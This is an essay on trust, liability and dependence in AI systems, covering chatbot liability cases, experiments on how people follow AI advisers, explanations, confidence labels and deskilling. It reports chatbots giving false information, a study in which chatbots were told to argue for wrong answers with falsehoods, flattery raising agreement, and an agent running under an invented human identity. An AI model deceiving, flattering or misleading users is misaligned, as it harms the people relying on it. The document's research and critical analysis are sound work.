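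The patient receives the same letter in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find out who knew about the weakness and whom they told. If the developer knew and kept quiet, it failed in integrity, and the hospital and the radiologist may both have acted sensibly. If the developer did not know, it may still have tested carelessly. Once the developer tells the hospital, much of the responsibility for old machines passes to the hospital. The hospital can pass some of it to the radiologist by telling her, but only if she can act on the warning, which she cannot do if the hospital allows her four minutes a scan.

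### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts and tribunals have started with simpler cases, in which a company's chatbot gave false information directly to readers, without going through a member of staff. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer included a link to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the reduction within a week, and was refused. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that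 it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. It also argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website and that its contract terms protected it. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, noted that the airline gave no reason for the first claim. Rivers thought the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

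The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found all five. On reliance, Rivers asked why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and why they should assume that the bereavement page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. The airline's contract argument failed because it never produced the terms.

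Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02. Of this, $650.88 was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, $36.14 was interest, and $125 was tribunal fees. The order did not require the airline to apologise or fix the chatbot.

The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot it deployed. The decision does not discuss who built the chatbot, and the airline had not told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary on the case, the lawyer Sookman (2024) sees the decision as an incremental step from older law on companies' pre-programmed tools. The decision offers only modest support for a general rule, since the sum was tiny and Air Canada argued its case badly. An airline that produced its contract terms, as Air Canada did not, might do better.

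Later rulings in Germany point the same way. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports a May 2026 judgment against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in aesthetic surgery and medicine, titles that neither held. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making these claims, though the judgment was not yet final. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compared the Canadian decision with a German one still under appeal and saw a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for what chatbots on their own websites tell people. A company might then be unable to avoid liability by blaming the developer or vendor.

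In June 2026 another German court held Google responsible for its AI-written search summaries. Two publishers had sued after the summaries associated them with scams (Android Authority, *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong*, 2026). The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources themselves, and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Schneier and Sanders, in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), welcomed the ruling as the kind of accountability that people need. Google both develops and deploys the summaries, so the court did not have to choose between developer and deployer.

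A company is not bound by every wrong answer its chatbot gives. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* separates whether a chatbot could change a contract from whether a customer reasonably relied on it. Much depends on what the company led the customer to expect. A chatbot that gives opening hours on a public page invites less reliance than one that greets the customer by name inside her account. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* would apply the existing doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business can be bound by somebody it allows to seem to speak for it. On this view, a chatbot's promise can bind the business without the chatbot being treated as a legal person.

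These cases are a good guide to what a hospital's chatbot may tell patients, but a poorer one to the missed tumour. None involved an operator who read the output and signed it, so none shows how a court would divide the fault between a hospital, its radiologist and the developer.

### Passing the blame on

If trust is spread over many parties, each can blame another. The developer can say the hospital should have tested the tool on its own machines. The hospital can point out that the radiologist signed off, and the radiologist can reply that they had only four minutes. All three may be partly right, and the patient still doesn't know who is responsible.

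*No One to Blame* (2026) describes two ways in which accountability for AI breaks down. It can be spread over so many actors that none of them has to answer, or it can be directed at something that cannot be held accountable, such as an AI agent, which nobody can sue or imprison. The study lists 20 conditions that contribute to these breakdowns and finds 17 of them in the case of an AI agent called OpenClaw. In one arrangement, the agent operated under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, uses the term "blame leakage" for blame that falls first on an AI system and does not then reach its deployer.

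Longer chains make the problem worse. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a software project in which one AI agent plans, others design and write the code, and others review and test it. A programmer who approves the design and never rereads it keeps relying on the agent that produced it as other agents build on that design. A hospital would be in the same position if one program marked the scan, another drafted the report from the marks and a third wrote the letter.

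The usual reply is that the parties can divide the responsibilities before anything goes wrong. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the language model responsible for accepting and answering prompts. In its scheme, the integrator who connects the model to other software is responsible for acting on its answers, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. Each accepts its part voluntarily, which is why others can hold it to that part. Ryan would object to giving the model a share, but its developer could take that share without changing the rest of the scheme.

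In the hospital case, the developer might agree to list the scanners on which it had tested the tool and to report any new fault within a week. The hospital might agree to test the tool on its own machines and observe a minimum reading time, and the radiologist might agree to record when and why she overruled the tool. After the miss, an investigator could compare what each party did with what it had agreed to do.

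*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that deployers should be liable, because they decide whether to use a system and how much authority to give it. But the threat of liability only gives them a reason to be careful, and any penalty comes after an incident. Until then, trust has to rest on limits on what the system can do. A hospital could, for instance, make it impossible for its software to send a letter that no radiologist has signed.

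Dividing responsibility in advance has its own weakness, because whoever writes the agreement can use it to avoid blame. A large developer with good lawyers may write a contract that leaves every risk with the hospital, which shifts the blame before a failure instead of after it. The patient is not a party to that contract. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also warns that a party made to carry the whole burden becomes liable for things it could neither know nor control.

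Separating who answers to the patient from who finally pays eases both worries a little. The hospital could compensate him at once, as Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt, and then recover the money from the developer if the developer had concealed the fault. The patient would not need to know anything about the chain. But to recover the money, the hospital would have to show where the fault lay, which is difficult when neither its staff nor the developer can say why the tool missed the tumour.

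## How can people judge a system they cannot see into or check?

If the hospital asks why its tool missed the tumour, the developer can hand over the software, the training scans and the millions of numbers inside the model, and still nobody may be able to work out the reason from them. *Opacity* means that a system's users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. It removes one of Lee and See's three bases for trusting automation, which they call process. The radiologist can still ask what the developer made the tool for, but otherwise she has to judge it by its results.

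A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool learns a good deal about its false alarms but very little about its misses, because she often doesn't find out the results. When the tool marks a harmless shadow, a biopsy shows the mistake within days. When it misses a tumour and she agrees that the scan is clear, nobody orders a biopsy, and the tumour is found only if the patient falls ill, perhaps years later and at another hospital.

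*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why people who ask chatbots for advice may have trouble judging it. They mostly ask about things they do not already know, so they are unlikely to notice an error. Financial or dietary advice can take years to prove wrong. A rejected job application has many possible causes besides the chatbot's suggestions, and a question about history or a family quarrel may never get a definite answer.

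### How many answers would a person have to check?

Suppose the tool errs on 5% of scans, and the radiologist learns the truth about 20 scans. About 36% of radiologists in her position (0.95^20) would find that the tool was right on all 20. If the tool errs on 10% of scans, as in the earlier examples, about 12% still would.

To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below 5%, a user needs to check 59 answers and find them all correct. A tool with a 5% error rate would get that many right in a row less than one time in twenty, since 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is below 0.05. If one answer is wrong, the user needs to check 93 in total and find no other errors. For an error rate below 1%, the user needs 299 correct answers in a row.

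If she can check only one answer in ten, she needs about 590 uses to get 59 checked answers. The calculation holds only if the answers she checks are a fair sample, which biopsied cases are not, and if the tool stays the same. If the developer updates it, she could have to start counting again. Jones and colleagues would have had this problem as users, because the model they had used for three experiments was no longer available for the fourth.

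A single error rate also hides how often a tool misses tumours, which matters most to the patient. Suppose one in every 100 people screened has a tumour. A tool that never marked anything would be right on 99 scans in 100 and would miss every tumour. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 5% of tumours, the hospital would need to see it find 59 in a row. That would take about 5,900 scans and somebody to establish whether each person had a tumour. Hospitals that pooled their records could do this much sooner than one radiologist.

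Few people check chatbots systematically. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI. Only 14 always verified its answers, 39 never did, and the rest did so some of the time.

Chatbot answers also do not make checking easy. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers from two collections of real conversations, along with the user's next message. When an answer contained something checkable, 28.7% of users questioned or disputed it. About 32% of these checkable answers invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The saved records may have lost some links. They also do not show who looked an answer up elsewhere, so 28.7% is not the share of answers that people checked.

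### What people learn from an adviser's record

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people adjust to how reliable an AI adviser has been. Each participant first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two options and stating how confident they were. The questions were hard enough that people got about half right. Participants then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers.

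The adviser was usually a chatbot. The researchers assigned it one of the two answers and told it to argue for that answer as effectively as it could, with false statements if necessary. The first four conversations gave it a record. A "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" one half the time and an "unhelpful" one never. In the fifth, the adviser disagreed with every participant, and the researchers counted how many switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

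| Experiment and adviser | People | Final question | Feedback | Switched: helpful record | Switched: mixed record | Switched: unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot | 123 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, chatbot | 128 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, chatbot | 106 | One they were sure of, and right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
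| 3, chatbot | 97 | One they were sure of, and right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, chatbot | 140 | One they were sure of, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | 123 | One they were sure of, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed the helpful chatbot much more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment, in favor of the adviser that was always wrong, could easily be chance because there were so few participants.

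The third experiment is the most informative because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and chose a final question on which the participant was confident and correct, so the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer. The 67% of people who followed the helpful chatbot gave up a correct answer, partly because of its good record.

Four correct answers in a row are weak evidence. An adviser that is right four times in five would give four correct answers in a row 41% of the time. Four wrong answers in a row are much stronger evidence, because the same adviser would give them only once in 625 times. Yet in the first experiment, where people were unsure of their own answer, 61% followed a chatbot that they had just watched fail four times. There were only two options, so they could have used the chatbot's consistent errors to find the right answer by choosing the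 other option.

Participants noticed some of the chatbot's errors. In the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with people who received no feedback, they accepted 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones during the first four conversations. But doubting particular answers did not make them warier of the chatbot at the end. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 50% confident in their own view were almost as likely to accept a false answer as a true one, while people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the true one. So knowing the subject gives people some protection, as long as they retain that knowledge.

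People were also poor at telling whether an adviser had failed through a lack of competence or a lack of integrity. After the first experiment, participants who had used the unhelpful chatbot thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes and that somebody had told it to mislead them.

In the fourth experiment, some participants had another person as their adviser. Across all five conversations, people agreed with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. A good record helped the chatbot much more than the human adviser. These results are weak evidence that people would prefer software to a doctor, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew no more than the people they were advising. Participants also were not told whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Most of those talking to the chatbot guessed correctly, but about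 half of those talking to a person thought it was an AI.

The first three experiments used students at one American university, none of the four paid people for correct answers, and each participant had all five conversations in one sitting. A radiologist might do better, because she has training and a career to protect, and her tool is not designed to persuade her. But half of the students learned immediately and with certainty whether the advice was right, an advantage she lacks.

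### Mistakes that no person would make

Even when people see a system's mistakes, they can draw the wrong conclusion. A person who cannot add two small numbers will not be able to solve an equation, so a person's mistake on an easy problem is good evidence that they will fail at harder ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, where it often fails. They call this tendency human projection.

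In one study, ChatGPT 3.5 and a group of people tried 414 mathematics problems from an international school test. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, but the problems that people found hard were not the ones ChatGPT failed. Other participants then predicted whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would solve a given problem. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though they relied on this assumption only about half as much as when predicting a person. Their expectations of ChatGPT fell further when they learned that it had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one.

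The argument depends on AI being good and bad at different things from people, not on the scores of ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date.

To see how projection affects the use of AI, Dreyfuss and Raux had people assign 60 tasks, one at a time, to either an AI or a human. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. After seeing the results of their own choices, participants decided who should do ten tasks of each kind. Giving the easy tasks to humans and the hard ones to the AI would produce 14.4 successes on average, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only humans.

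Projecting human abilities onto an AI pushes people towards using it for everything or for nothing. Someone who sees the AI beat humans on hard tasks concludes that it must be better at easy ones too. When the AI had a name, appeared to type its answers and had its behaviour described in human terms, 34% of participants used it for everything and 55% found the best division of tasks. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% found the best division. This somewhat challenges the view that people need to see into a system to use it well, since participants did better when the presentation emphasised that they couldn't.

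The same habit can also make people give up on a good system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The errors were equally useless, but some were easier to understand. For example, if a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to put the seat would be an easier error to understand than a discussion of baby food brands. Trust fell 75% more after the stranger errors than after the more natural ones. Only 39% of parents who saw the stranger errors then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more natural ones, and 1.3% used it, compared with 3.3%.

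Most of Dewey's answers were useful, so many of these parents probably missed out on useful answers. But they had seen only errors and had no figure for its overall accuracy, so it was reasonable for them to treat a bizarre answer as a warning. The radiologist faces the same problem if her tool marks a shirt button as a tumour. She may start to ignore it, even though it finds faint tumours that she would miss.

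### Explanations

Even with an accurate error rate, the radiologist would not know which of today's scans the tool has got wrong. Many designers hope that explanations will let her identify those scans by judging whether the tool's reasons are good.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI model. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of them. People who also saw a written explanation followed correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time against 69.9%. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, which they did 37.7% of the time, against 40.0% without an explanation. Their accuracy still rose by about three points because the advice was usually right. The most accurate group judged 66.9% of the cars correctly, less than the 75% they would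 have got by always following the advice.

So the explanations reduced undertrust without helping people spot errors. Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate verdicts from the AI, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. These participants followed the AI's overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The increase came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. Participants took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had made the advice equally accurate when the verdicts conflicted.

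In another experiment, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Participants in the 2026 study *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. They got 49.8% of the questions right after seeing the AI's answers and 48.8% after also seeing its explanations.

Only some explanations help people judge an AI system. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, describes a finding that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also cites work in which explanations improved people's decisions about what to delegate by showing where the model's reasoning differed from a human's. Another review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and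 wrong answers. In the same experiment, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or with explanations that contradicted themselves.

These successes all gave people something to compare with what they already knew or could look up. If the tool outlines the shadow it flagged, the radiologist can examine that shadow herself, whereas an explanation that merely sounds sensible gives her another claim to accept without a way to check it.

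### Confidence labels and warnings

Developers can also have a system display a confidence level with its answers. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw the chatbot's confidence as a label or a percentage, some saw sources, and some saw neither. Half the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose for a blood-pressure drug at five times the recommended amount.

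People could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 on average on a five-point scale. They rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, so the label made as much difference as correctness did, although the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the answer was right. Such labels would help people a little if a system's confidence tracked its accuracy, but would mislead them by the same amount if the system was confidently wrong.

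Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label or source no longer detectably affected their trust. Trust fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale after a wrong answer and rose by about half a point after a right one. It fell most when the chatbot had been confident and wrong, so Warren and colleagues suggest that developers err on the side of caution.

People may also differ in what they think a confidence figure means. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked, so she didn't need to. A developer who showed her "85%", meaning the chance that the answer was right, would encourage her to check less.

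More detailed uncertainty signals have had mixed effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertainty about relations within the answer led them to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking.

General warnings seem to lower trust without improving judgement. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read about the risks of using chatbots for health information trusted them less on every measure. Yet they were still fairly confident about when to rely on one, and just as confident as the other participants. Lower trust may be an improvement if people trusted the chatbots too much to begin with, but the ratings alone can't show whether they did.

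### A friendly manner

Many companies give their chatbots a warm, enthusiastic style. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested how this style affects people who are free to check the answers. They asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was right half the time. One group got plain answers, and the other got the same answers with emojis, an opening compliment on the question and an offer to explore the topic further. A browser extension recorded which web pages people visited.

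When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high in the warm group. The paper stresses this result, but the estimated effect when the chatbot was right was nearly as large and only just missed the usual threshold for significance. The simplest reading is that warmth makes people agree more, whether the answer is right or wrong. Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right overall, as expected with a chatbot that is right half the time. If the chatbot were usually wrong, the same warmth would lead people to get fewer questions right.

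Jones and colleagues similarly found that people were more likely to end up agreeing with the chatbot when it flattered them in its first message. They did not assign the flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

Being able to check the chatbot's answers did not solve the problem, because people decided whether to check mostly based on their general view of chatbots. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. They were not detectably more likely to check when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

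### Opaque doctors and opaque medicines

Somebody might object that this holds AI to a standard medicine has never met. Patients cannot follow a radiologist's reasoning, and the radiologist may not be able to say exactly what caught her eye. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. People trusted both radiologists and aspirin, and they were mostly right to do so.

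The usual reply is that patients rely on other people who have checked the doctor or the aspirin, or who can be held liable if things go wrong. Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to test it on large numbers of people and show a regulator the results, which no patient could gather for himself. A doctor has passed examinations and worked under supervision, and a licensing body can stop her from practising. If she is careless, the patient can sue her or her hospital. These safeguards also have to be good ones. The United States did not require proof that medicines work until 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in several countries.

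On this reply, trusting an opaque AI system can be reasonable if someone has vetted it the way regulators vet medicines and licensing bodies vet doctors. Someone could vet the scan-reading tool this way because it has only one job. Its developer can run it on thousands of scans whose outcomes are known, and an independent body can repeat the test with scans the developer has never seen.

A general chatbot is harder to test in this way. People ask it about all kinds of things, and if Dreyfuss and Raux are right, its success on hard questions does not reliably predict its success on easy ones. A developer may also replace the model within months of the test, whereas a medicine stays the same. A regulator could require a new trial for every version, but would then have to decide how large a change counts as a new version.

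Another weakness in the comparison with the doctor is that she is accountable for the reasons she gives. The patient can ask her why she thought the scan was clear, and another doctor can dispute her answer. Her answer may not describe how she actually reached her judgement, and a chatbot can give reasons just as fluently. But she can lose her licence for inventing a reason to cover a mistake, a penalty the chatbot doesn't face.

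## What happens to trust when people cannot do without the system?

A patient who doubts his doctor can usually see another one, but he cannot ask for a different scan-reading tool, and a radiologist who has used the tool for years may no longer read scans well without it. *Dependence* means needing a system or an expert because one cannot do the task, check the result or go elsewhere. People who depend on a system keep using it whether or not they trust it, so a large number of regular users is poor evidence that the system has earned their trust.

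### Three kinds of dependence

Some people lack the skill to do the task themselves. A tourist who reads no Japanese needs an app to translate a menu. If the app is more accurate than guessing from the photographs, he will follow it every time, even if he knows it gets two dishes in five wrong. His constant use shows only that he has no better option, and he may have a low opinion of the app.

Other people lack the knowledge to check the result. People can sometimes check work they couldn't do themselves. Hardly anyone can cut a key, for example, but anyone can tell whether it opens the door. The patient, though, can neither read his scan nor tell whether somebody else read it correctly. If he has a vague doubt about the letter, he can't say what is wrong with it, so he behaves as he would if he trusted it. Users who never see a system's errors may also carry on as the errors mount up, as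 people without feedback did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Still others have no alternative, such as a claimant whose benefits come from the tax office. If software decides the claims, she will submit hers even if she is sure that it treats people like her unfairly, because she needs the money. An airline with a misleading chatbot may lose passengers, and its managers may notice, but a tax office will receive about as many claims as before even if its automated decisions have harmed claimants.

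Employees are often in a similar position. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of American adults said they would be unwilling to have a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. If their employers introduced one, many of them would presumably stay in their jobs anyway.

The radiologist may depend on her tool in all three ways: the hospital chose it for her, she rarely learns what it missed, and in time she may lose the skill she had before it arrived.

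### How skilled people become dependent

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how people lose skills to machines. She wrote mostly about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

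Taking over requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. An operator who was once expert but has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner, so that its output swings back and forth around the target. When he sees an odd reading, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged a correction. He also remembers less about how the plant works, because people retain knowledge that they use often. He has little feel for the plant's current state, whereas operators in manual plants developed one by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Yet he has to step in only when something is probably wrong, and that takes more skill than usual.

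Automation can leave operators unable to check the work as well as unable to do it. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. The company may also have installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who then has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task".

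In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that is not possible, practise on a simulator. She thought that making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, and that the next generation would not have these skills.

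This loss of skill can increase reliance without changing trust. Lee and See listed operators' confidence in their own ability among the things that affect whether they rely on a machine, so an operator who loses that confidence may use the machine more without trusting it more.

Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Anyone counting users on the day shift would have concluded that these operators accepted the automation. She offers the case as a sign of how much skill matters to people and how dull it is to watch a machine, so the operators may have trusted the automatic system well enough but disliked their jobs.

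### Doctors with the AI switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at whether doctors lost skill after working with AI. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, and from then on they used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

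The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

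Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% on days when the AI was on, a drop that could be due to chance. Their rate was about three points lower still on the surrounding days without AI, so a hospital that compared only these two sets of days would conclude that the tool improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit found in randomised trials of such tools may come from comparing doctors who use AI with doctors who have got worse at working alone. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell without knowing whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

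The study has serious weaknesses. The four centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took on more people from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), thought the heavier workload might explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Zhou points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which could affect how many adenomas they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

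van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to other things, which is harmful only if the hospital lets the old skill disappear. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, much as Bainbridge did for plant operators, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own study as a way of generating hypotheses.

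A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. These results make a loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely for this group, although the two studies measured different things. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then 36.3%. The last figure is harder to interpret because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase and all had been learning on the job for many months.

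The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors had got used to looking less hard rather than forgotten how to find adenomas. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance when software marks the polyps. Patients seen on days without AI would be worse off either way, but the cause matters because doctors can drop a habit much faster than they can relearn a skill.

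### Growing less sure of checking

People who use chatbots for many kinds of problem may have similar trouble checking answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German institute of technology over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, while people became less confident that they could prove that their answers to harder problems were correct.

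Participants also solved four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation with constraints. The easiest was solved correctly by 95.2% of them and the hardest by 47.8%. The share who believed they had solved the hardest correctly was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who had.

The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, all volunteers, and some people left and others joined between surveys. The study had no comparison group, so something other than AI could have caused the change. It measured people's confidence that they could check an answer more than their success at checking, and falling confidence may be an improvement for people who had been overconfident. But if the pattern holds in larger studies, people are using AI more while feeling less able to tell whether it is right.

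### More use without more trust

Quinnipiac asked American adults about both use and trust, in April 2025 and again in March 2026, when it interviewed 1,397 people. Quinnipiac University Poll gives these results for the two years:

| Share of American adults who | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Had used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Said that they had never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
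| Thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Thought they could hardly ever trust it | 24% | 27% |
| Expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |

Because the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of adults must have used AI for research without the level of trust reported by the 21% who trusted it. This minimum assumes that everyone in the 21% had also used AI for research. The same calculation gives a minimum of 15% for a year earlier. In both years, about half of the adults answered that AI is right "only some of the time", and using such a source is not foolish if they check what matters.

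Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found use rising, from a third of adults in 2024 to about half, although the wording of the question changed in between. It found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. More people expected AI to harm them than to benefit them, though Pew asked about expected effects rather than trust.

Programmers use AI more than most people do. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, summarized its 2025 annual survey in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents were using or planning to use AI tools, up from 76% a year earlier, while trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29%.

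Almost half of the programmers in a 2026 survey said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). The 30,903 respondents were volunteers, so they may not be typical of programmers.

### Overtrust, or reliance without trust?

One explanation of heavy use is overtrust, meaning that people think a system is better than it is and so stop checking it and stop practising, whatever they tell pollsters about AI in general. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Doctors in such trials know how to do the task and are presumably free to disagree with the software,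 so a lack of skill or of alternatives does not explain their mistakes well.

The other explanation is reluctant reliance, in which people use a system they do not trust because they see no better option. The surveys fit this explanation better. So does the software engineer Marc Backes's account in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026). He said that the industry, not his manager, was pushing him to use AI. "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind," he said. However, he complained that work had become less fulfilling, not that the AI was unreliable.

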